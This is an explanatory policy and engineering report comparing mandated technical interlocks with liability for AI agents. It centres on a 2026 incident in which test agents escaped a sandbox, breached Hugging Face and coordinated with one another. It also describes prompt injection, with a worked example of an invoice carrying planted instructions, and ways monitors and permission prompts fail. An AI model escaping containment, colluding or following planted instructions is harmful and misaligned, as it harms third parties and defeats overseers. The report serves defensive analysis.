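# Technical interlocks and legal liability as ways to make developers limit what AI agents can do

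## Why developers may give agents too much freedom, and two ways to change that

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools or machines, as well as producing text. With the right connections, it can pay an invoice, delete a folder or log in to another company's computers. What it can do depends largely on its developer, the company that builds the model or the agent. Before release, the developer decides what the agent can reach, what it can do there, and what a person can undo afterwards. Those decisions make up the agent's upstream design. Lawmakers who think developers give agents too much freedom have two broad remedies. They can require particular technical safeguards, or they can make developers pay for the harm agents cause and let them choose their own safeguards.

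### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for millions of developers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

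An OpenAI agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed. Researchers who reviewed the activity dated the first hijacked Hugging Face accounts to May, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised that the test could continue, according to the reconstruction from OpenAI's disclosures by Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026). On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and made repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face.

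There they ran code on dozens of servers, gained full control of one, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that they also used four accounts on four other services. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, cites a study by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and 700 of them joined the attack.

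Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. A day later OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended, it traced the intrusion to its own agents. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July. In CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, two of Reuters' sources instead said that OpenAI realised its role because of Hugging Face's announcement, and another recalled that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by then. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to name them. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Nguyen and colleagues count a longer delay of 64 days, from the first internal sighting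 in May to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last copy of the model still running.

Inquiries, bills and lawsuits followed. A coalition of 15 US states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI that its decision to continue testing had been "reckless". He included 16 detailed questions, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Anthropic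 had already disclosed that three of its models broke into three websites during tests. In Europe, formal investigations could open as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

### Why a developer may limit an agent too little

Much of the coverage described the agents as having gone rogue. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". OpenAI's own findings bear Cools out to a large extent. When its engineers repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of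 thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, and they did not run on this test. OpenAI estimates that they would have called out its security team more than a day before the breach. (That estimate is for the monitoring in use by late August, after the company had studied the incident, so the July version might have done worse.)

OpenAI had a good reason for one of these omissions. It wanted to know the most its models could do, and a tester learns little about that from a model that refuses to attack software. That reason doesn't explain why a company would leave off monitoring it already has, since watching a test need not change its result.

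Developers may give agents too much freedom partly because limits make agents slower and less capable. An agent that stops for approval before each payment is slower than one that doesn't, and an agent without internet access cannot look anything up. A customer comparing two agents sees how much work each gets done, but not the accident that a limit would have prevented. Limits can also slow a developer's own research. OpenAI described its first emergency controls as coming "at the cost of research velocity", and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

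The other reason is that much of the harm falls on strangers. Suppose a limit would cost a developer $2 million a year in lost sales and engineering time, and would prevent accidents that cost $10 million a year on average. The developer bears $1 million of the accident costs, in refunds and departing customers, and people with no connection to it bear the rest. The limit is worth having, yet the developer saves $1 million a year by leaving it out. In general, a limit that costs *C* and prevents expected harm *H* is worth having whenever *H* is greater than *C*. A developer that bears only a share *s* of the harm gains from the limit only when *s* × *H* is greater than *C*. When *C* lies between *s* × *H* and *H*, the limit would benefit society overall, but the developer would lose money by adopting it.

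A developer usually bears some share of the harm its agents cause. Customers who suffer harm leave or demand lower prices, and a scandal is expensive for a company that is preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was that summer. The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit the calculation neatly either. OpenAI lost its own research cluster, weeks of training and a great deal of engineering work, which was arguably more than Hugging Face lost. A company that knew the odds would probably have paid for the monitoring out of self-interest. OpenAI wrote that the wider implications of the early signs "were not yet understood", and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. So a developer can also set too few limits because it misjudges the danger. This matters for the choice of remedy because liability works through the developer's own calculation,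 and it will do little in advance to restrain a developer that puts the chance of harm near zero.

### Who controls what

OpenAI built the model, ran the software around it, supplied the computers and set the task. But most agents reach the public through several parties. For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. One company trained the model, another built the agent on top of it, and a member of the shop's staff gives it the day's complaints. The shop is the deployer, the party that puts an agent to use in a business or service.

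| Party | What it controls | What it often cannot see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, including what the model tends to refuse; monitoring of use on its own servers; the decision to release | Which tools and accounts others connect to the model |
| Agent builder | The software around the model: which tools exist, which actions wait for approval, what the agent logs, what someone can undo | How the model was trained; how much power the deployer's accounts carry |
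| Deployer | Accounts and passwords, spending ceilings, access to data, staff instructions | The inside of the model and of the agent software |
| User | The task, and the answer to each request for approval | Nearly everything else |

Suppose the agent sends $50,000 to a fraudster who wrote a convincing complaint. The model's developer might have made it more suspicious through better training. The builder could have put a ceiling on refunds into the tool, and the shop could have given the agent an account with only a few thousand dollars in it. The employee could have read the request before approving it. All four had some chance to stop the payment, but the effort required varied widely, and the ceiling probably required the least. Each party's role also depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model,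 lets anyone run it on their own machines and can no longer monitor its use there.

### What an interlock is

An interlock is a technical device that makes a dangerous action impossible unless a set condition is met, whatever the operator or the agent tries to do. For example, switches in a microwave oven's latch cut the power when the door opens, so the oven cannot heat with the door ajar. For the shop's agent, an interlock could be a payment system that rejects any refund above $200 without a code from a manager's phone.

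Developers also use safeguards that resemble interlocks but work differently. A warning label on the oven door helps only people who read and heed it. A company policy that staff must check large refunds depends on them doing so even when they are busy. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes what it is likely to do but leaves the dangerous actions possible.

The Hugging Face incident shows why that last difference matters. One agent's reasoning included the sentence "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but it carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents, under the same conditions, declined to take part. A safeguard that depends on the model's judgement will hold in some runs and fail in others, and developers run thousands of agents. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured is a very large gain for so simple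 a change, but it makes failures rarer without ruling them out.

Monitoring can serve as an interlock if it holds an action back until the check is complete, but not if it only alerts an engineer after the event. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so an agent could still do a lot before it is paused.

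An interlock also may not make an action truly impossible. Anyone with a screwdriver can defeat the switches in a microwave oven, and manufacturers accept this because users seldom try. But an agent under pressure to finish a task may try thousands of times. OpenAI's closed test environment was itself meant to be an interlock on internet access, and the company had tested and validated it beforehand.

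### Three kinds of liability

Liability influences developers by making them pay for harm, or expect to. Most liability in the United States rests on negligence, which Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, defines as a failure to take reasonable measures to prevent or reduce a harm. Under negligence, a defendant who took reasonable care owes nothing, even if the harm was severe. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, gives the example of blasting with dynamite, where debris may land in the wrong place despite every precaution. Product liability makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects in their products, including design defects. Many US courts judge a design much as they would judge a person's care, by asking whether the manufacturer could reasonably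 have made the product safer, so product liability can be less strict than its reputation suggests.

In a negligence case, Hugging Face's lawyers would have to show what a careful lab would have done in July 2026, with no earlier incident of the kind for comparison. Under strict liability, they would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents caused the loss. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that experts disagree over which rule should apply and described the law as "all a bit unwritten" (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, 2026).

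### Requiring a precaution or charging for harm

An interlock is a precaution, a measure that lowers the chance or size of harm but costs money or makes the agent less useful. Liability is an incentive to take precautions, so the two are not competing options, though people often treat them that way. A developer that fears a lawsuit may well install an interlock. It may also train the model better, delay the release, buy insurance, or do nothing and hope that no one sues.

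The comparison is therefore between requiring a precaution and charging for harm. An interlock mandate is a legal rule that requires an interlock before any harm has happened. A legislature or regulator chooses the precaution, and the mandate needs its own incentive, usually a fine that a developer owes for lacking the device even if nobody gets hurt. With liability, the developer chooses the precaution and owes money only once someone has suffered harm and claimed for it. In terms of the earlier calculation, liability is meant to raise the share *s* towards the whole of the harm, while a mandate takes the decision away from the developer.

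Either approach could have failed in July 2026. If a law in force that spring had required developers to cut models off from the internet during hacking tests, it would have changed little, because OpenAI had already set out to do that. A rule requiring developers to monitor every such test live, and to stop it at the first unauthorised connection, would have come much closer to working, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. Under strict liability, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face its losses if Hugging Face had asked for them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action at that time, and called on policymakers to work out a legal framework for the new risk. Liability is a weak incentive if victims don't claim their losses, although a developer cannot count on every victim to forgo a claim.

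### Four tests of good upstream design

Comparing the two remedies requires some idea of what makes a limit on an agent good, whichever remedy produced it. A good limit is the responsibility of the party able to set it, stays on while the agent is in use, costs less than the harm it prevents, and changes as new hazards appear.

The first test follows from the chain of control. A duty on the model developer to cap refunds would achieve little, since that developer may not know that the shop exists. It would be just as ineffective to give the shop a duty to make the model harder to fool.

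OpenAI's safeguards did not stay on in all uses. They protected the public products but were missing from the test. Safeguards on commercial agents can also lapse, for a more ordinary reason. People who must approve every small step soon approve without reading, or look for the setting that turns off the approval requests. A limit that works only in a demonstration should not count as a safeguard.

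A limit that costs $2 million passes this test if it prevents $10 million of harm, but fails if the agent could do only $500,000 of damage. The test guards against limiting agents too much, an error that is easier to miss because nobody investigates work that an agent never did. It is also the hardest of the four tests to apply, because the cost of a limit shows up in sales and schedules, while the harm it prevents has to be estimated from events that may never have happened before.

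The last test conflicts with the second, because a limit that nobody can switch off is also hard to improve, and agents change faster than ovens do. The repairs in early July addressed the weaknesses that OpenAI had found by then, but within days the agents had found others. OpenAI has since tied one of its rules to ability. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every training run or test in which a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule applies to new models without being rewritten, but it covers only the kind of danger that OpenAI had in mind, which it learned about from a break-in.

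## How interlocks on AI agents work

The model inside an AI agent produces only text. To pay an invoice, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that specifies a payment tool, an account number and an amount. An ordinary program then reads the request and carries it out. Interlocks are built into that program or into the systems it uses, such as the operating system or the bank's systems, so they can block a payment whatever led the model to request it.

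The model's own judgement is weaker protection because attackers can influence it through the text it reads. They can plant instructions in emails, web pages and files, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. A well-trained model usually ignores these instructions, but that can depend on the wording, and an attacker can try many wordings. A rule that blocks payments above $5,000 works the same way whatever the text says. It also guards against the model's own mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. But the rule checks only the amount, so it blocks an honest payment of $6,000 and allows a fraudulent one of $4,000.

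Some developers put a second model between the agent and its tools. In Claude Code, a programming agent, a classifier reviews the riskier actions before they run, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to approve something it shouldn't, and the files and web pages the agent has read because they may contain hostile text. The classifier can therefore serve as an interlock, but it still relies on a model's judgement. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

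### Six types of interlock

| Interlock | What enforces it | What it bounds | What it costs in usefulness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials | The system that holds the data or account | Which tools and records the agent can reach, and for how long | Someone must arrange access for each kind of job | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Isolated environment with restricted network access | The operating system, and a filter on outgoing traffic | Which files the agent can change and which servers it can contact | New tools and sites need setting up | Damage inside the environment; leaks through permitted sites |
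| Spending and rate caps | The payment provider or the tool's server | Total loss in a given period | Large or urgent jobs wait | Losses below the cap |
| Confirmation before irreversible actions | The software that runs the tools | Actions on the list that needs approval | Delay and somebody's attention | Approval without reading; actions missing from the list |
| Separation of untrusted data from commands | A program that runs a plan fixed in advance | The influence of outside text on what the agent does | Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds | False values; documents that properly contain instructions |
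| External stop | A person or program outside the agent that can end its process or cancel its credentials | How long a harmful run lasts | Interrupted work | Everything that happened before the stop |

Developers often combine permissions and isolation to limit what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a version of Claude Code that can run commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment whose boundaries the operating system enforces. The boundaries also apply to any script the agent writes and launches. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and it reaches the internet only through a proxy, a separate program that holds a list of approved sites. Both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys over an open network, or use free access to files to alter the system and escape the sandbox. When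 Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the user's real credentials for the code repository stay outside the sandbox. The agent holds a limited substitute, and the proxy attaches the real credential only after checking, for example, that the agent is writing to the branch the user chose.

Anthropic warns in its product documentation that an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read. Narrow permissions can also make agents less useful. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes Progent as a language in which developers write fine-grained rules about tools and data. In tests reported in *AutoDojo* (2026), Progent reduced agents' usefulness by up to 7 percentage points.

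Caps and confirmation matter even without an attacker. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case from *The New York Times* in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A spending cap on his bank card would probably not have prevented this, because the agent agreed to the sponsorship in correspondence and never reached the payment stage. A rule that held back any message committing him to spend money would have worked, but the software would have to recognise a commitment in free text, which is much harder than reading a number in a payment form.

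An external stop is most useful against harm that builds up slowly and does very little to prevent harm from a single bank transfer. It can work without a person watching. Claude Code's automatic mode stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

### An invoice with a planted instruction

Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL, the best-known system for separating data from commands, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two models. The planner receives the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a short program before the agent has read anything from outside. The quarantined reader extracts values from documents but cannot call tools. An interpreter then runs the program and tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A policy checks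 each proposed tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny", as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

Suppose a clerk tells an accounts agent to pay a $4,200 invoice that arrived this morning from Harlow, a printing firm. Someone who has broken into Harlow's email has added two sentences to the invoice in white text on a white background. One gives a new bank account, and the other tells the agent to email the company's supplier list to an outside address.

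1. The planner writes a program from the clerk's request alone. The program finds the email, reads the invoice, gets the payee's account number, pays and reports back.
2. The agent opens the attachment in a sandbox that can contact only the mail server, the company's records and the bank.
3. The reader comes across the planted sentences and may well follow them, but it has no tools. It can do no worse than return false values. The program has no step that emails a supplier list, so that part of the attack fails here.
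4. The reader returns the amount and the attacker's account number, and the interpreter tags both as coming from an email attachment.
5. The payment policy accepts account numbers only from the company's supplier records. If the planner's program took the number from the invoice, the interpreter blocks the payment. If it looked the number up in the records, the money goes to Harlow and the clerk may never learn of the attack.
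6. The amount has to come from the invoice, so the policy lets it through up to a cap of $5,000. Above that, the software holds the payment and shows the clerk the payee, the amount and the source of each.
7. The agent pays with a credential that works once and expires after ten minutes. The bank releases the money at the end of the day, and until then the clerk can cancel.

An attacker who changed the amount to $4,900 would get past all of this, and the company would overpay Harlow by $700. The company would catch the change if someone had built a check that compares the invoice with the original order.

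Fixing the plan in advance blocks many attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack and found that 97 of the attacks needed an action that the honest plan would never contain. Stopping the rest depends on policies like the one in step 5, and some attacks defeat those too. If Harlow were a new supplier, for example, its account number would appear only on the invoice. Garby and colleagues tested a similar task, in which the agent reads a file and pays whoever the file names. Their own system, which lets the planner mark chosen outside data as trusted in advance, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures the attacker had replaced the contents of that file. Withdrawing the planner's power to trust the file blocks the attack, but it also makes the honest payment impossible, because the payment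 instructions come from the file. Someone then has to telephone the supplier to check them.

The protection also depends on the tags staying attached when one agent passes data to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three cooperating agents its own CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent copied text from a database into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent therefore treated a line planted in the database as a trusted command and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, prevents this by sending data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner cannot read.

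### What separation costs in usefulness

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and the extension on 112 multi-step professional tasks with five models. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extension lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. On a separate set of tasks, with 949 attack attempts per model, CaMeL reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the extension reduced it to zero.

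Those experiments used the separation alone, without policies on individual tool calls. Adding policies can reduce task completion much more. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each, it completed 67% of runs with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With so few tasks, the margin of error is around 25 points either way, though a second model showed a similar fall. Results were no better with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL cut successful attacks on it from 31% to zero, but completed tasks also fell from 64% to 30%, according to *AgentSys* (2026).

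Much of this loss comes from rules that fit the task badly. On the same banking tasks, Garby and colleagues' system completed 75% of runs with its checks always on. In a small case study in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), with five trials of each set-up, policies written for the situation blocked every attack, and the agent still finished its legitimate task every time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes agent designs that look for a permitted route when a rule blocks the original one. But *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a measurement study of multi-agent systems, found a limit to how much usefulness better system design alone can recover, so some loss seems to remain whatever the design.

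Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these comparisons make interlocks look more burdensome than they are. The unprotected agent in such tests acts without human approval, whereas many real products ask a person to approve every consequential action, so they counted the approvals each design needed. With o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, an agent that asked every time needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. Tagging the data and asking only when an action broke a rule reduced this to 32, and hiding untrusted data from the planner reduced it to 19. The agent that always asked finished 24% of tasks without any approval, compared with 59% for Prudentia, a design whose planner knows the rules and plans to avoid breaking them.

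Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user makes one decision instead of ten, but a mistake in that decision can affect all ten jobs. Kolluri and colleagues state that such checks replace human approval only as a defence against attack. If the model misunderstands a harmless request, its action may be wrong even when every tag is correct.

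Whether the interlock is worth the lower success rate also depends on how often attacks succeed without it, and on standard tests they now rarely succeed against the best models. In the Peters-Gill study, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 without CaMeL, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. On those numbers alone, a developer would give up 13 points of success rate to prevent very few successful attacks. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests.

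Attack success rates varied widely between models in a newer evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The evaluation ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. Against Anthropic's latest models, the rate was 0.09% without extra safeguards and zero in automatic mode. A rate of 0.09%, or about one attack in 1,100, is tolerable for an agent that summarises news, but much less so for one that holds a company's bank credentials and reads email from anyone.

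### Why a general agent is harder to interlock than a press or an oven

A power press can have a control that works only while the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand. This takes away little that operators need, because nobody has a good reason to put a hand under the ram as it descends. Nobody has a good reason to run a microwave oven with the door open, either. In both machines, the designer knows the dangerous state in advance, a simple switch can detect it, and no customer wants it.

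Most of the abilities that make an agent dangerous also make it useful. Deleting a folder may be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it started deleting copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Uploading code is routine if it goes to the team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one, so Anthropic now gives its classifier information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. An interlock for such actions has to test the circumstances, and sometimes what the user meant, which a switch can't detect.

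Agents that operate a computer through its screen are the hardest to restrict with rules about actions, because their basic action is a click at some position. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same click might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. A policy on clicks is therefore nearly useless. The researchers could still separate planning from reading, but the planner had to prepare for screens it couldn't see. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, against five for an agent with named tools. With five attempts at each task, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. On a single attempt, they completed 28% of the same tasks. A fake cookie banner inside an advertisement could still draw the agent to an attacker's site, because closing cookie banners was already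 part of the plan.

A builder can avoid some of this by choosing the agent's tools with interlocks in mind. If a tool for paying suppliers has separate fields for payee and amount, a rule can test each one, whereas it can test almost nothing when the agent controls a mouse. But an agent with only the payment tool can do far fewer things, so a builder who sells one product to many kinds of business will be reluctant to give up mouse control.

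### How interlocks lapse in use

Confirmation is the easiest interlock to add, but it probably also loses its effect most easily with repeated use. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. A high rate proves little by itself, since most of the commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve.

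To test whether people pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The 13.6% may understate how careful people are with their own files, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with its classifier. The decline over a session is more troubling, because it suggests that each additional request makes the others less effective.

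Users also remove the checks, much as many American drivers bypassed the seat-belt interlock of 1974. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and these rules were often broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests switched off.

One remedy is for agents to ask for permission less often. A sandboxed agent, confined to one folder and a few websites, can do most things there without asking. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use, according to Inventive HQ's *how to manage permissions and sandboxing*. People can then save their attention for the decisions that need it. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier review the agent's steps in all his own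 coding, but reviews each step himself when the work affects other teams.

Another remedy is to make a few limits harder to waive. Anthropic has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. The user can still leave automatic mode or run the command by hand, so these limits slow people down without stopping them. A developer could remove both options, but that would also block users who have a good reason to run the command.

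### Which safeguards developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic survey of agent safeguards. It covers 30 widely used agents, using public information up to the end of 2025, and has no information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety. Developers documented a sandbox or similar isolation for nine agents and a way to pause or stop 20. Four agents that act on their own had no documented way to stop them, and nine agents had no documented guardrails. Three programming agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments and logging in.

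These counts reflect what developers disclose. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments, so the index surely missed some safeguards. Several products, including Claude Code, have also changed since.

According to the index, makers of consumer agents tend to build guardrails in, while companies that sell platforms for building agents mostly leave them to the customer. Seven of the 13 business platforms offered guardrails that customers could set up but documented no isolation. HubSpot's platform requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without it. On some platforms, customers can't stop one agent without stopping all of them or withdrawing the whole deployment. A business that buys such a platform can lower the spending limit on an agent's bank card, but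 it can't sandbox software that runs on the seller's servers.

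## The case for requiring interlocks by law

Developers still sell some agents without sandboxes, spending caps or external stops, although all of these exist. Supporters of a mandate see no reason to wait for an accident to change that. Their case is strongest for harms that money cannot repair. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, a court can order the money returned, but if it publishes a clinic's psychiatric records, no payment will make them private again. If it opens the wrong valve at a chemical works, the people with the strongest claim to compensation may be dead. Liability can still deter a developer that expects to pay for deaths, but a developer may not expect the harm, as in July. An interlock that is already in place works even if nobody at the company believes in the danger.

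Requiring interlocks also works regardless of how much money the company has. A start-up with $2 million can release an agent capable of causing $50 million of damage, but it can't lose more than $2 million even if a court awards the full $50 million. An interlock that caps the agent's payments limits losses equally well at a start-up and a rich company, whether the founder is reckless or careful.

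A mandate binds every competitor at once, which can matter even when developers pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year from accounts agents, and each company's agents cause $8 million of harm a year that a particular limit would prevent. If both adopt the limit, their agents become slightly less useful and each company loses $3 million. If only one adopts it, that company loses $15 million, because customers move to its rival, which gains $12 million. After paying for any harm, a company earns the following, in millions of dollars:

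| | Rival has no limit | Rival has the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company has no limit | 92 | 104 |
| Company has the limit | 85 | 97 |

Whatever its rival does, each company earns $7 million more by leaving the limit out. Both therefore leave it out and earn $92 million each, although each would earn $97 million if a law required the limit. The example assumes that prices stay the same. A company that pays $8 million a year for accidents would probably charge more and lose some of the customers it had gained, so full liability should work better in practice than these numbers suggest.

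An interlock is also fairly easy to inspect before any harm occurs. An inspector can tell an agent to pay $6,000 through a tool with a $5,000 cap and see whether the payment goes through. No similar test can show that an attacker will never persuade a model trained to refuse the payment to make it, because the inspector can try only a tiny share of the possible wordings. Inspectors can still miss flaws in an interlock. OpenAI had tested and validated the closed environment that its agents escaped from, and an inspector who ran the same tests would probably have passed it.

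### Why engineers prefer barriers to warnings

Safety engineers prefer precautions that depend less on people doing the right thing at the right moment. Under ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machines, designers first remove hazards through the design itself, then guard against those that remain, and warn users only about what is left. The developer of an agent that handles invoices could remove the main hazard by giving the agent an account that can prepare payments but not send them. A spending cap would be a guard, and a notice that the agent can make mistakes would be a warning. The notice costs the developer almost nothing, but it leaves the user to catch every error.

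Engineers also want a guard to be independent of the thing it guards, and their standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed its history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the target into position, and if the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits prevented this. On the Therac-25, AECL left most of this protection to software, some of it reused from older machines.

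Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software was still setting the magnets and missed the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. AECL, the manufacturer, had left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion.

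The Therac-20's software contained the same error. A physicist at the University of Chicago found it after noticing that students who typed unusual sequences kept blowing the machine's fuses. The independent circuits had limited the effects of a potentially fatal error to blown fuses, and nobody had known the error was there. The Therac-25 also displayed obscure error messages so often that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, much as users of programming agents approve requests without reading them. AECL's eventual repairs included new hardware that could shut off the beam without relying on the software.

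Training a model to check its own actions resembles AECL's approach, because whatever causes an error in the model's action may also cause an error in its check. A transaction limit enforced by a bank is independent of the model, just as the Therac-20's circuits were independent of its software. This independence matters more than whether the safeguard is hardware.

The Therac-25 case is better evidence for interlocks than for laws requiring them. The makers of the Therac-20 had fitted its interlocks, and the US Food and Drug Administration then allowed AECL to sell the Therac-25 without them. A regulator that does not know which interlocks matter may approve a design that omits them.

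### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union wrote the engineers' order of preference into its AI Act of 2024. The Act places most of its duties on the "provider", roughly the developer that puts a system on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". They must then add control measures, where appropriate, for risks they can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the article doesn't specify a particular device. A developer might comply by using a sandbox, or might decide that better training had made the remaining risk acceptable.

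Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The overseer must be able to override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 14*. A safe state can be harder to define for an agent than for a power press, which is safe when its ram is stationary. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some of them in neither place. The article also calls for overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness is probably a weak remedy, since most of Anthropic's testers let a plainly dangerous command through.

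Article 14 comes closest to a true interlock in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to faults and errors, for example with backups and fail-safe plans. They must also protect the systems against inputs designed to make a model err, which seem to include instructions planted in an invoice.

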